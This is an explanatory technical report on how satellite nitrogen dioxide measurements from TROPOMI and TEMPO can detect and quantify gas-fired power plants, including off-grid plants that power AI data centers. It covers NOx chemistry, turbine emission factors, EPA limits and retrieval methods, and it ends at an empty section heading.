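# Detecting individual gas-fired power plants from satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide

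## Why would nitrogen dioxide reveal a gas-fired power plant?

Nitrogen dioxide (NO2) forms when fuel burns in air, and it is one of the easier pollutants to map from orbit. Satellites have done so since the 1990s, at first over whole industrial regions and now, in good conditions, over single power stations. Plants that run on natural gas release NO2 from their turbines or engines. If a plant emits enough, and the air around it is clean enough, a satellite can detect its plume without the owner's consent or a visit to the site. The smallest plant that a satellite can detect, in megawatts, depends heavily on how the owner treats the exhaust.

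### Nitrogen from the air

Chemists group NO2 with nitric oxide (NO) as nitrogen oxides, or NOx, because in daylight the two gases turn into each other within minutes. Some of the nitrogen in a coal plant's NOx comes from the fuel, because bituminous coal is 1 to 2 percent nitrogen by weight, according to the National Academies' *Nitrogen Compounds*. Natural gas has no significant organic nitrogen, so nearly all of a gas plant's NOx forms from nitrogen in the air. Air is about 78 percent nitrogen, in molecules so tightly bound that they rarely react. In a hot enough flame, oxygen atoms break these molecules apart and form NO, which engineers call thermal NOx. Jenkins, in *Facts At Your Fingertips*, attributes most of the NOx from combustion to this process, and its yield depends on temperature.

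The carbon in a tonne of gas determines how much carbon dioxide a plant releases by burning it, whatever the burner design. The amount of NOx is not fixed in this way, because engineers can reduce it by cooling the flame or treating the exhaust. Two plants with the same electrical output can therefore differ tenfold or more in the NOx they emit.

Most NOx leaves the stack as NO, which the satellites do not measure. In the air, NO reacts with ozone to form NO2, while sunlight splits some of the NO2 back into NO, until the two reach a fairly steady ratio. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) uses a value of 1.38 units of NOx for each unit of NO2, so a little over 70 percent of the NOx is NO2, which a satellite can measure. Close to a large source the share is lower, because the fresh NO uses up the local ozone faster than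 the wind can replace it. The NO2 therefore peaks some way downwind of the stack.

Engineers usually state the mass of NOx as if all of it were NO2. A molecule of NO weighs about two-thirds as much as a molecule of NO2, so the stated mass would otherwise change as one turned into the other.

### What makes the gas suitable for satellites

NO2 looks brown because it absorbs violet and blue light, and satellite instruments detect it by the same absorption. Sunlight passes down through the air and reflects off the ground back up to the satellite, and NO2 along the way absorbs a little of it at characteristic wavelengths. TROPOMI, the European instrument that now maps NO2 worldwide about once a day, measures this absorption between 405 and 465 nanometres, as *Satellites capture socioeconomic disruptions during the 2022 full-scale war in Ukraine* describes.

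Analysts use the missing light to calculate a column density, which is the number of NO2 molecules above a unit of ground area, at any height. The usual unit is molecules per square centimetre. A column of 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre is very little gas, about three-quarters of a kilogram of NO2 over a square kilometre.

NO2 is also useful because it is short-lived. *Quantification of nitrogen oxides emissions from build-up of pollution over Paris* gives NOx a lifetime of 1 to 12 hours before further reactions remove it. A wind of 5 metres per second carries the gas about 70 km in four hours, so much of what a plant has emitted is still within some tens of kilometres of it. Maps of NO2 are therefore patchy, with high values near sources and low values between them. *Evaluating Sentinel-5P TROPOMI tropospheric NO2 column densities with airborne and Pandora spectrometers* notes that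 sparse networks of ground monitors have trouble capturing that pattern. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, lasts long enough to build up throughout the atmosphere, so even a big power station usually adds less than one percent to the column in a pixel a few kilometres wide.

Because of its short lifetime, NO2 does not accumulate, so a satellite that passes in the early afternoon measures only the last few hours of emissions and misses those from the night before. The satellite also needs daylight and a mostly cloudless sky.

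Traffic and industry release the same NO2 molecule as power plants do, and soils and lightning add more, so the molecule itself doesn't identify its source. The background, meaning the NO2 that would be over a site without the plant in question, can easily exceed the plant's own contribution.

### From regional maps to single stacks

The earliest long satellite record is from GOME, a European instrument, and runs from March 1996 to June 2003, according to the ESA Climate Office's *New satellite records track nitrogen dioxide from 1996 to 2021*. SCIAMACHY overlapped with GOME and continued until 2012, and the record from OMI, a Dutch and Finnish instrument, begins in October 2004. These instruments were built to study large-scale chemistry. The finest grid in the European Space Agency's GOME and SCIAMACHY records is half a degree, or about 55 km from north to south, which is too coarse to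 distinguish a single power station.

In 2011 a team under Steffen Beirle combined OMI's column measurements with wind patterns to estimate the NOx emissions of individual cities directly. EPOnline's *Satellites Measurements of Megacity Emissions Far Exceed Computer Estimates* (2011) reported that the team's figure for Riyadh was three times as high as earlier estimates. That figure still combined emissions from the city's cars and power stations.

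TROPOMI, launched in October 2017, has pixels as small as 3.5 by 5.5 km. Beirle's team used it to study Riyadh again in *Pinpointing Nitrogen Oxide Emissions from Space*. They distinguished individual power plants from the city's heavy pollution by mapping where the wind carries away more NO2 than it brings in. Beirle said the method locates sources with an accuracy of up to two kilometres, according to idw's *New method improves identification and quantification of nitrogen oxide sources by satellite*.

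NASA's TEMPO keeps pace with the Earth's rotation in geostationary orbit, so it can measure North America up to twelve times a day, with pixels of about 2 by 4.5 km. Its data begin in August 2023. Goldberg's *Contrasting the TEMPO and TROPOMI Views of Tropospheric NO2* counts at least thirteen active satellites that measure nitrogen dioxide, though most have coarser pixels than TEMPO and TROPOMI.

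### Power plants that serve one customer

Most large gas plants sell electricity to a grid and already appear in other records. In the United States, many have continuous emission monitoring systems (CEMS), instruments in the stack whose hourly readings the owners report to the government. A satellite estimate adds little information about these plants, but comparing it with the CEMS readings can show how accurate the satellite estimate is.

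Captive plants, which a company builds to supply a single customer rather than the public grid, are the more interesting case. Since about 2024 the typical new customer has been a compute campus, a site of one or more data centers that train or run AI models. Developers build these plants because a grid connection can take years. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) describes a tracker of more than a hundred such gas plants in the United States and reports that operating capacity nearly doubled between June and October 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that was about to start operating off the grid with more than five hundred gas engines of 4.25 megawatts (MW) each.

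Much of the rest is still only planned. In *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, Martos counted 189 gigawatts (GW) of American gas capacity in development to power data centers directly as of August 2026. A substantial 16.9 GW of that was under construction. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports local opposition and doubts about reliability, so the 189 GW total is not a forecast of what will be built.

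Researchers who study how states might verify an agreement to limit AI have proposed using power consumption to detect large training runs, the long computations that produce a model. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues list ten methods, including energy monitoring and remote sensing of data centers in visible and infrared light, but do not mention exhaust emissions. A campus that generates its own power does not appear as a load on the grid, and Koopmanschap and Barten, in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), name off-grid generation as a fairly simple way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. Of the eight proposals they review, five include power monitoring and six include satellite surveillance, but their analysis of detection methods does not consider exhaust gases either. Scher and Thiergart come closer in *Mechanisms to Verify International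 Agreements About AI Development* (2025), where they suggest surveillance of off-grid generation as well as the grid. They estimate that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 MW.

That omission is a little surprising, since an operator who leaves the grid for gas turbines avoids the grid's meter but emits a plume of NO2. Measuring the plume would also complement ordinary satellite photographs, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines as a way to follow construction. Photographs can show that a site has turbines, and NO2 downwind is evidence that they are running. But this method would miss a campus on nuclear power, which would emit no NOx from its generation, and Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of covert power from reactors of the kind that drive aircraft carriers.

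### From fuel to plume to megawatts

When a gas-fired power plant burns fuel, the flame releases NOx, which the wind carries away in a plume. A satellite then measures NO2 columns. To learn the plant's output from these measurements, an analyst must estimate an emission rate, assign it to a particular plant, and infer the megawatts from it.

A gas plant producing 100 MW at 35 percent efficiency burns about 20 tonnes of gas an hour. Its emission factor is the mass of NOx it releases per unit of electricity. For a plant without exhaust treatment, 1 kg per megawatt-hour (kg/MWh) is a reasonable round figure; Gauld and colleagues inferred 0.93 kg/MWh for untreated turbines at one site. Multiplying the emission factor by the plant's output gives its emission rate, 100 kg of NOx per hour.

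Now let the wind blow at 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h. Each kilometre of the plume's length then holds about 5.6 kg of NOx. If the plume is 10 km wide, that comes to 0.56 kg per square kilometre, of which about 0.4 kg is present as NO2. The plant has added roughly 0.5 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre to the column. (The sum ignores chemical loss, which would lower the figure farther downwind.)

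Gauld and colleagues measured an average column of 2.2 × 10¹⁵ around Southaven, Mississippi, on the edge of Memphis, in the spring and summer before the turbines for xAI's Colossus 2 data center started up there. The imaginary plant would raise a column like that by about a quarter, in a strip whose direction changes with the wind. The same increase would be much easier to find over a remote desert.

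Run backwards, the chain involves three claims that people often confuse.

Detecting a plume means finding that NO2 rises above the background and its noise in a pattern that fits the wind. It does not require knowing what produced the gas. Failing to detect a plume does not prove that a plant is idle, because a clean plant running at full power may not produce a detectable plume either.

Quantification means estimating how many kilograms an hour the source emits. This requires the wind speed, the ratio of NOx to NO2 and an estimate of chemical loss, and the result can be badly wrong even when the plume is unmistakable. When Gauld and colleagues tested their method on seven American power plants with continuous emissions monitoring systems (CEMS), the satellite estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average and had to be corrected.

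Attributing nitrogen dioxide to a plant means claiming that it came from that plant and no other, and a sharper image helps only up to a point. At Southaven, a utility's gas plant stands about 1.5 km from the Colossus 2 turbines, less than the 2 km that Beirle gave for locating a source. Gauld and colleagues ruled out the utility's plant by checking its CEMS record, which showed only about 20 kg/h, and by comparing the nitrogen dioxide columns before and after the new turbines started running. A stack record or a construction date can therefore settle the attribution when a satellite map alone may not.

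The last step is to estimate the plant's output in megawatts by dividing its emission rate by an emission factor, which the satellite does not measure. A rate of 100 kg/h could come from a 100 MW plant that emits 1 kg/MWh or a 1,000 MW plant that emits 0.1 kg/MWh.

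## How much nitrogen oxide does a gas-fired plant emit per megawatt?

A gas turbine with no NOx controls emits about 1.45 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour. With the best controls, it emits about 0.03 kg. A 100 MW plant might release 3 kg an hour or 145 kg an hour while burning the same amount of gas. Most of the difference depends on how hot the flame burns and whether a catalyst cleans the exhaust.

### Why flame temperature matters so much

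Thermal NOx forms in two steps. An oxygen atom reacts with a nitrogen molecule to make one molecule of NO and a free nitrogen atom, which then reacts with an oxygen molecule to make a second NO. The first step is slow and limits the overall rate. Near 1,800 kelvin (about 1,500 °C), a rise of 100 degrees roughly triples its rate.

Thermal NOx rises exponentially with temperature but only linearly with time, according to *Stationary Gas Turbines* (2000), a chapter of AP-42, the US Environmental Protection Agency's handbook of average emission factors. A few small hot pockets can therefore produce most of the NOx in a flame whose average temperature is modest.

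Older turbines have many hot pockets because they burn gas in a diffusion flame, in which the fuel and air mix as they burn. The temperature peaks where the proportions are just right for complete combustion. The turbine takes in far more air than the fuel needs, but most of the surplus enters downstream, too late to cool the flame. EPA reports that emissions can also vary by 30 percent or more with the humidity and temperature of the incoming air, partly because moisture absorbs heat in the flame.

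### Cooling the flame and cleaning the exhaust

The oldest way to reduce NOx is to inject water or steam into the flame, usually less than the weight of the fuel. The water absorbs heat and lowers the peak temperature, which can cut NOx by 60 percent or more. It also reduces the turbine's efficiency by 2 to 3 percent, although the extra mass flowing through the turbine raises its output by 5 to 6 percent.

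Most modern turbines use lean premixed combustion instead. The combustor mixes the gas with a large surplus of air before burning it, so no part of the mixture burns at the peak temperature. Manufacturers sell this as "dry low-NOx" because it needs no water. A flame this lean is close to going out, so a small, richer pilot flame keeps it alight.

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes NOx from the exhaust. The operator injects ammonia upstream of a catalyst, and the ammonia and NOx react on the catalyst's surface to form nitrogen and water. The reaction needs exhaust at roughly 230 to 455 °C. If the gas is hotter than that, both the NOx and the ammonia pass through unreacted. EPA gives a removal rate of 65 to 90 percent for a system in good working order. Owners usually add SCR to a turbine that already has a low-NOx combustor. If the combustor brings NOx down to 25 parts per million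 (ppm), a catalyst that removes 90 percent of that leaves 2.5 ppm.

Newer turbines don't necessarily produce less NOx before the exhaust reaches the catalyst. Manufacturers raise efficiency mainly by raising the firing temperature, which also produces more NOx. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) notes that several of the large, efficient models sold since 2013 have guarantees of 25 ppm. Some older, less efficient designs have guarantees of 15 ppm or less.

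### From parts per million to kilograms

Regulators and manufacturers state NOx as a concentration in dry exhaust, corrected to 15 percent oxygen. Without the correction, an operator could lower the reading by diluting the exhaust with air. Converting that concentration to an emission factor takes three steps.

The first step is to calculate the mass of NOx emitted per unit of fuel energy, which American engineers measure in millions of British thermal units (MMBtu). Burning one MMBtu of natural gas with no surplus air produces about 8,710 cubic feet of dry exhaust. Adding air until the exhaust contains 15 percent oxygen multiplies that volume by about 3.5, to roughly 30,900 cubic feet. Each part per million (ppm) of NO2 in the diluted exhaust amounts to 0.031 cubic feet, which corresponds to an emission rate of about 0.0037 lb/MMBtu.

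The second step multiplies by the heat rate, the fuel energy a plant burns to generate one megawatt-hour. A heat rate of 10 MMBtu/MWh corresponds to an efficiency of 34 percent, which is typical of a turbine working alone. The third step converts pounds to kilograms:

kg/MWh = ppm × 0.0037 × heat rate × 0.4536

For a turbine at 25 ppm, this gives 0.0925 lb/MMBtu, then 0.925 lb/MWh, then 0.42 kg/MWh.

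Published conversions agree closely. *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the Environmental Integrity Project, an American advocacy group, equates 2 ppm with 0.007477 lb/MMBtu. The federal limits reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Table 1 to Subpart KKKKa of Part 60* (2026) equate 25 ppm with 0.092 lb/MMBtu and offer 0.38 kg/MWh as an alternative limit. The alternative is a little below 0.42 kg/MWh because it implies a more efficient turbine, with a heat rate of about 9 MMBtu/MWh.

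| Plant and controls | NOx, ppm at 15% oxygen | lb/MMBtu | Heat rate, MMBtu/MWh | kg/MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant with SCR | 2 | 0.0074 | 7.6 | 0.026 |
| Single turbine with SCR | 2 | 0.0074 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Turbine with the best lean premixed combustion, no SCR | 9 | 0.033 | 10 | 0.15 |
| Trailer-mounted turbine at its usual guarantee | 25 | 0.093 | 10 | 0.42 |
| Turbine with water injection, AP-42 average | 35 | 0.13 | 10 | 0.59 |
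| Turbine with no controls, AP-42 average | 86 | 0.32 | 10 | 1.45 |
| Coal plant, round figure | n/a | 0.15 | 10.5 | 0.7 |

At the same heat rate, a turbine with average uncontrolled emissions emits about 43 times as much nitrogen oxide per megawatt-hour as one emitting at 2 ppm. The 0.93 kg/MWh that Gauld and colleagues inferred for the Colossus 2 turbines is between the values in the trailer-mounted and uncontrolled rows.

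The coal figure in the table is a rough estimate for an American plant with some emission controls. Coal plants range from less than 0.3 kg/MWh with a good SCR system to more than 3 kg/MWh for an old boiler without one. An uncontrolled gas turbine emits about twice as much NOx per megawatt-hour as the coal plant in the table, despite gas's reputation as the clean fossil fuel.

The AP-42 figures are averages from old tests, and individual machines can differ from them considerably. EPA gives its factor for uncontrolled turbines the top quality rating, A, but rates its lean premixed factor D. The lean premixed factor, 0.099 lb/MMBtu, corresponds to about 27 ppm, which is near the guarantee for a trailer-mounted turbine and well above the best current designs. Local inventories can have the same problem. *Turbine Natural Gas Fired All Sizes with Water Injection and SCR*, from San Diego's air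 pollution district (SDAPCD), uses EPA's uncontrolled factor with an assumed 90 percent reduction. The result is about 0.15 kg/MWh, more than four times the figure for a turbine that achieves 2 ppm.

### Turbines, combined cycles and engines

A simple-cycle plant sends its hot exhaust straight up the stack. A combined-cycle plant first uses that exhaust to boil water and drive a steam turbine, so it generates more electricity from the same fuel and the same NOx. Bird and colleagues use heat rates of 10.7 MMBtu/MWh for simple-cycle turbines and 7.6 for combined-cycle plants. At the same NOx concentration in the exhaust, a combined-cycle plant would therefore emit about 29 percent less NOx per megawatt-hour.

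Combined cycles also make SCR easier. The boiler cools the exhaust, and engineers can place the catalyst inside it, where the temperature suits the reaction. The exhaust of a large simple-cycle turbine can be too hot for an ordinary catalyst. But a combined-cycle plant takes longer to build, and developers sometimes run its gas turbines alone until the steam section is ready. EPA points out that the turbines run without SCR during this period, which can last for years, because the boiler that will hold the catalyst hasn't been installed.

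Trailer-mounted turbines are small enough to travel by road and can start running soon after they arrive. Many derive from aircraft engines, which are compact for their output. Combustors that reach 15 ppm need more burners and more elaborate controls, and EPA found that the trailer-mounted models with guaranteed emissions below 25 ppm were less efficient and had lower output. A catalyst adds another bulky structure and requires a supply of ammonia. An operator can fit one to a mobile turbine, but this loses some of the speed of deployment that made the turbine attractive.

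Reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders as a car engine does, have the widest range. EPA's *Natural Gas-fired Reciprocating Engines* (2024) gives an uncontrolled emission factor of 4.08 lb/MMBtu for four-stroke lean-burn engines near full load, and 2.21 for rich-burn engines. At the 9.0 MMBtu/MWh that Bird and colleagues assume for engines, those factors give about 17 and 9 kg/MWh, many times the figure for an uncontrolled turbine.

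These two numbers are not suitable for a new data center because they come from tests that EPA compiled by 2000, when most such engines drove compressors on gas pipelines. Modern lean-burn engines use much more air and emit far less. EPA's separate standard for large new gas engines is 1 gram per horsepower-hour, or about 1.4 kg/MWh, so an engine that just meets it emits about as much as an uncontrolled turbine. SCR can remove up to 90 percent of that, though EPA says it works best on engines with a constant load. When the load varies, the system may inject too little ammonia to remove the NOx, or so much that ammonia escapes.

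The OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has a computing capacity of 1.4 GW, according to SemiAnalysis. Engines that only just met the federal standard would release about 2 tonnes of NOx an hour to supply that much power, or about 200 kg an hour if SCR removed 90 percent of the NOx.

### Start-up and part load

The figures in the table assume a plant running steadily near full output, as do manufacturers' guarantees. Lean premixed combustion is hard to keep stable when the turbine slows down, so the control system sends a larger share of the fuel to the pilot flame, which burns hotter and makes more NOx. Turbines with water injection have a similar problem because the operator must reduce the water to keep the flame alight. SCR is also less effective when the exhaust temperature departs from the design value, and during a cold start the catalyst does little until it warms up.

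EPA examined readings from continuous monitors in turbine stacks and found that emissions rise slowly as load falls, but that turbines can generally meet their limits down to 70 percent load. Below that level a much looser limit applies, which the agency's proposal set at 96 ppm for larger turbines and 150 ppm for smaller ones. At a heat rate of 10, those limits equal 1.6 and 2.5 kg/MWh, though the heat rate gets worse at part load. A well-run turbine may emit far less than the limits allow, but they show that a full-load guarantee is a poor guide to emissions at lower loads.

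The looser limit also applies for longer than the dips themselves. A single dip below the threshold puts the whole hour in the part-load category, and EPA judges compliance on a four-hour average that blends the hourly limits. A turbine must run for at least six hours without a break before the full-load limit alone applies to any four-hour average. Temperatures below about −18 °C also trigger the looser limit.

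Machines without controls, by contrast, emit less NOx at lower loads. Uncontrolled turbines do so because their flame is cooler. AP-42's emission factor for uncontrolled lean-burn engines falls from 4.08 to 0.85 lb/MMBtu when the load drops below 90 percent.

A compute campus that runs day and night needs few starts, so start-up emissions should matter less there than at a plant that runs only for the evening peak. Part load could matter more, because a campus with no grid connection needs spare generation in case a turbine fails. The simplest way to provide it is to run extra turbines, each below full output. If the operator holds them under 70 percent of full output, the campus could emit several times as much NOx per megawatt-hour as it would at the guaranteed rates.

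### What the 2026 federal limits require

EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), issued in January, applies to turbines whose construction began after December 13, 2024. Its limits depend on each turbine's fuel input and on how heavily the owner uses it over twelve months. The megawatt sizes below assume a heat rate of 10 MMBtu/MWh.

| New gas-fired turbine | Use over 12 months | Limit, ppm | kg/MWh at a heat rate of 10 |
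|---|---|---|---|
| Large (above about 85 MW) | Above 45% | 5 | 0.08 |
| Large, less than 38% efficient | 45% or less | 9 | 0.15 |
| Large, at least 38% efficient | 45% or less | 25 | 0.42 |
| Medium (about 5 to 85 MW) | Above 45% | 15 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 45% or less | 25 | 0.42 |
| Small (up to about 5 MW) | Any | 25 | 0.42 |
| Temporary, small or medium | Up to 24 months on site | 25 | 0.42 |

Only the 5 ppm limit assumes SCR. In its December 2024 proposal, the agency judged SCR justified for heavily used turbines of every size, but it later decided the cost was reasonable only for large ones. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* describes the change as a weakening of the standards.

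Because EPA sets the limit turbine by turbine, a developer can build a very large plant without any turbine crossing the threshold for SCR. To supply 500 MW of continuous power, large turbines in a combined-cycle plant at 5 ppm would emit about 32 kg of NOx an hour. Twenty 25 MW turbines could emit 125 kg an hour under the limit for medium turbines, or 210 kg an hour if they qualified as temporary.

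The temporary category has conditions meant to prevent abuse. If a turbine stays for longer than 24 months, EPA treats it as never having been temporary, and the owner is in violation for the whole period. Moving the turbine around the site or replacing it with another temporary one does not extend the 24 months. However, EPA requires little monitoring. The owner keeps a manufacturer's certificate of 25 ppm and, for a turbine more than five years old, proof of one performance test in the previous five years, but does not have to test annually. An outside analyst may therefore have no hourly stack record to compare with a satellite estimate.

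These standards are only a national minimum. EPA estimates that they will reduce NOx by at most 296 US tons a year by 2032, a tiny amount compared with what the plants now planned would emit. State and local agencies also issue construction permits, which often set much stricter limits for large plants.

### What data-center developers install

Bird and colleagues surveyed 74 gas plants that developers plan to dedicate to American data centers, with a combined capacity of 143 GW. They took emissions from permit documents where these existed and estimated them for projects that had not yet applied for permits. Based on the permits for similar plants, they assumed that these projects would use selective catalytic reduction (SCR). They found that simple-cycle turbines were the most common type among recently permitted plants. At least sixteen projects, totaling about 41 GW, would use combined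 cycles.

The largest plant with permit-based figures is Fermi America's Project Matador, near Amarillo, Texas. It would have 141 turbines and 11.2 GW of capacity, and its permit documents list NOx emissions of 3,590 US tons a year. If the plant ran at full output all year, that would be about 370 kg an hour, or 0.033 kg/MWh, almost exactly what the formula gives for a simple-cycle turbine at 2 ppm. An uncontrolled plant of about 260 MW would emit as much NOx per hour.

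Good controls therefore seem normal on paper for the big permanent plants. But a permit total assumes the controls work as the applicant describes, and actual emissions can be higher or lower. About half of the 74 projects had not applied for a permit by the end of April 2026, so their SCR is an assumption. Bird and colleagues also describe developers who seek permits meant for small polluters, for example by splitting a project into phases. These permits usually involve weaker controls and less monitoring.

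Most of these plants are still only planned, and the first equipment to arrive may be quite different from what is in the permits. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data-center projects, found developers using whatever they could get during a turbine shortage. This included mobile generators on semitrucks and turbines originally designed for aircraft or cruise ships, according to E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas*. Cleanview has since counted more than 8.8 GW of permitted engines from Caterpillar and turbines from its subsidiary Solar Turbines. Many of these machines fall into EPA's small and medium categories, for which the federal limits do not assume SCR.

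A campus may well start on trailer-mounted turbines and move to permanent ones later. If that lowered the NOx concentration from 25 ppm to 2 ppm, emissions at a steady 300 MW would fall from about 126 kg to 10 kg an hour, with no change in the power reaching the computers.

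## How does a satellite measure nitrogen dioxide?

A satellite measures nitrogen dioxide (NO2) from the slight change the gas makes in the spectrum of reflected sunlight. A spectrometer on board splits the light and records its brightness at hundreds of wavelengths. Software on the ground calculates how much NO2 the light passed through, subtracts the share in the stratosphere, and converts the remainder to a vertical column in the troposphere, the lowest 10 to 15 km of the atmosphere. A power plant's plume usually stays in the bottom kilometre or two, where the measurement is least sensitive.

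### Fitting the spectrum

TROPOMI measures direct sunlight once a day as a reference. Dividing the light from the Earth by this reference gives the reflectance at each wavelength. *TROPOMI ATBD of the total and tropospheric NO2 data products* (van Geffen, Eskes and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps that follow.

The ground, haze and air affect reflectance in a way that varies smoothly with wavelength, while NO2 absorbs in narrow, irregular bands. The software therefore models the reflectance as a smooth curve multiplied by the absorption of five substances: NO2, ozone, water vapour, liquid water and pairs of colliding oxygen molecules. It corrects for light that changes wavelength when it scatters off air molecules, then adjusts the amounts of the five substances until the modelled spectrum matches the measured one as closely as possible. Spectroscopists call this method differential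 optical absorption spectroscopy (DOAS).

The fit yields a slant column density, the amount of NO2 along the average path of the light from the Sun through the atmosphere to the satellite. The imaginary 100 MW plant without exhaust treatment would add roughly 0.5 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre along that path, which would dim the light near 440 nanometres by about 0.03 percent. TROPOMI's signal-to-noise ratio is typically 1,500, so the noise at any one wavelength is about 0.07 percent. The fit can detect such a small change only because it uses about 300 wavelengths at once.

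### Subtracting the stratosphere

The stratosphere has its own NO2, which comes mostly from nitrous oxide that drifts up from the ground. Over clean places, the stratosphere can hold more NO2 than all the air below it. For TROPOMI, the Royal Netherlands Meteorological Institute (KNMI) feeds the measured slant columns into a global chemistry model, TM5-MP, and takes the stratospheric column from the model.

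The TEMPO team relies on the fact that stratospheric NO2 varies smoothly from place to place. Nowlan, González Abad and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *TEMPO Nitrogen Dioxide Retrieval Algorithm Theoretical Basis Document*. The software discards pixels where a forecast predicts heavy pollution near the ground, averages the rest over a window of 15 degrees of longitude by 10 of latitude, and fills the gaps from their surroundings. The team expects an error of about 0.2 × 10¹⁵. This is significant compared with the imaginary plant's 0.5 × 10¹⁵, but the error changes over hundreds of kilometres, so it shifts a plume and its surroundings together and is unlikely to be mistaken for a plume.

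### From a slanted path to a vertical column

The air mass factor is the ratio between the slant column and the vertical column. The tropospheric column follows from

tropospheric column = (slant column − stratospheric column × stratospheric air mass factor) ÷ tropospheric air mass factor

In the stratosphere, the factor depends mainly on the angles of the Sun and the satellite. If both were directly overhead, the light would cross the stratosphere twice and the factor would be 2. At lower angles, the path is longer and the factor is larger.

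van Geffen and colleagues give an example from an almost cloudless pixel over the industrial area of Rotterdam on 4 July 2018. The slant column was 27.3 × 10¹⁵. The Sun stood 28 degrees from overhead and the satellite 31 degrees, which makes the stratospheric factor about 2.3. Suppose the stratosphere held 4 × 10¹⁵, a plausible summer value. It then contributed 9.2 × 10¹⁵ to the slant column and left 18.1 × 10¹⁵ for the troposphere. KNMI's tropospheric column for the pixel is 15.2 × 10¹⁵, so the tropospheric air mass factor must have been about 1.2.

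The tropospheric air mass factor is only about half the stratospheric value, because air scatters blue light strongly. Some sunlight is scattered back towards the satellite before it gets near the ground, and dark ground absorbs most of the light that reaches it. A molecule of NO2 at 300 metres therefore produces a weaker absorption signal in the spectrum than the same molecule at 8 km. Calculating the tropospheric factor requires information about how the NO2 is distributed with height, which can't be obtained from the spectrum.

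### Why the air mass factor matters most for a single plant

The height profile comes from a chemistry model. For TROPOMI, this is TM5-MP, which has a one-degree grid. At the latitude of Memphis, one cell covers about 500 TROPOMI pixels. The model spreads a power plant's emissions over the whole cell, so it contains no plume. TEMPO's profiles come from a NASA model, GEOS-CF, whose cells are about 25 km across. These are much smaller, but still several times wider than a young plume. A captive plant that opened last year may be missing from a model's emission inventory.

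An invented atmosphere with two layers shows what goes wrong. Let the sensitivity be 0.9 in the low layer and 2.0 in the high one, and let the model put half of the NO2 in each. The air mass factor is the average of the sensitivities, weighted by the share of NO2 in each layer:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.45

Now a plant adds 1.0 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre, all in the low layer. The slant column rises by 0.9 × 10¹⁵. The software divides this by 1.45 and reports an increase of only 0.62 × 10¹⁵.

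The averaging kernel describes this loss. For each layer, it is the sensitivity divided by the air mass factor that the software used, so in the low layer here it is 0.9 ÷ 1.45, or 0.62. TROPOMI's data files include a kernel for each pixel, so an analyst with a better estimate of where the NO2 is can substitute another profile without repeating the spectral fit. TEMPO's files contain the layer sensitivities and the model profile, which allow the same substitution.

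In *Improved catalog of NOx point source emissions (version 2)* (2023), Beirle, Borger and colleagues used the kernel this way for 1,139 NOx sources around the world. They placed all of each plume's NO2 at a height of 500 metres, based on evidence that exhaust from a 200-metre stack soon rises that high. They then multiplied the TROPOMI columns by the resulting correction of 1.61 ± 0.32. (The paper describes the plume's air mass factor as higher than the model's by this ratio, but it must be lower for the correction to raise the column.) The range reflects differences between sources, so the right figure for one plant could easily be 1.3 or 1.9. The correction also depends on the plume's height. Exhaust from a short stack on a small turbine might stay below 500 metres and need a larger correction.

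An uncorrected TROPOMI column can therefore understate the nitrogen dioxide in a plume by more than a third. Correcting it does not make a faint plume easier to detect, because the correction multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor.

### Clouds, bright ground and snow

Clouds hide the air beneath them, which usually includes the plume. KNMI assigns each TROPOMI pixel a quality value from 0 to 1 and recommends using only pixels above 0.75 for most purposes. This removes scenes in which clouds supply more than half of the light. For version 3 of the TEMPO data (V03), Nowlan and colleagues recommend using pixels with a quality flag of 0 (normal) and an effective cloud fraction below 0.2. The two cloud limits are closer than they appear, because a cloud four times as bright as the clear part of the scene supplies half of the light when it covers 20 percent of the scene.

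Partial cloud also affects TEMPO's measurements by lighting the spectrometer's entrance slit unevenly, which makes the spectral fit noisier. Liu, Chance and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO Mission Status*, plan to fix this in the version due around September 2028 and expect the fix to yield about 25 percent more high-quality observations.

Satellites detect NO2 near the surface more easily over bright ground, which reflects more light back up through the lowest air. Deserts combine bright ground with few clouds, and Beirle and colleagues class them as places where TROPOMI is highly sensitive to NOx. But the calculation also depends on an accurate value for the ground's brightness. TEMPO's values come from satellite records for 2000 to 2022, so they would be out of date where a developer has since cleared land or put up white roofs. If the new surface is brighter, the calculated air mass factor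 will be too low and the NO2 column too high. The error should be modest, because even a large campus fills only part of a pixel of about 10 square kilometres, but it could still matter when comparing a site before and after construction.

Snow is also bright, but it is hard to distinguish from cloud. KNMI's software estimates the air pressure at the height where the light is reflected and compares it with the pressure at the ground. Since version 2.8.0, the software has counted a snowy pixel as cloud-free only if the two pressures agree to within 3 percent. Nowlan and colleagues advise users to treat snow-covered TEMPO pixels with care.

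The Sun is also lower in winter, so its light takes a longer path through the atmosphere and less of it reaches the lowest air. Beirle and colleagues used only measurements taken with the Sun less than 65 degrees from overhead. Around the winter solstice, this limit excludes almost everything north of about 40° N at TROPOMI's overpass time. Memphis, at 35° N, meets the limit all year, but most of Europe is excluded for weeks or months.

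### How precise is one pixel?

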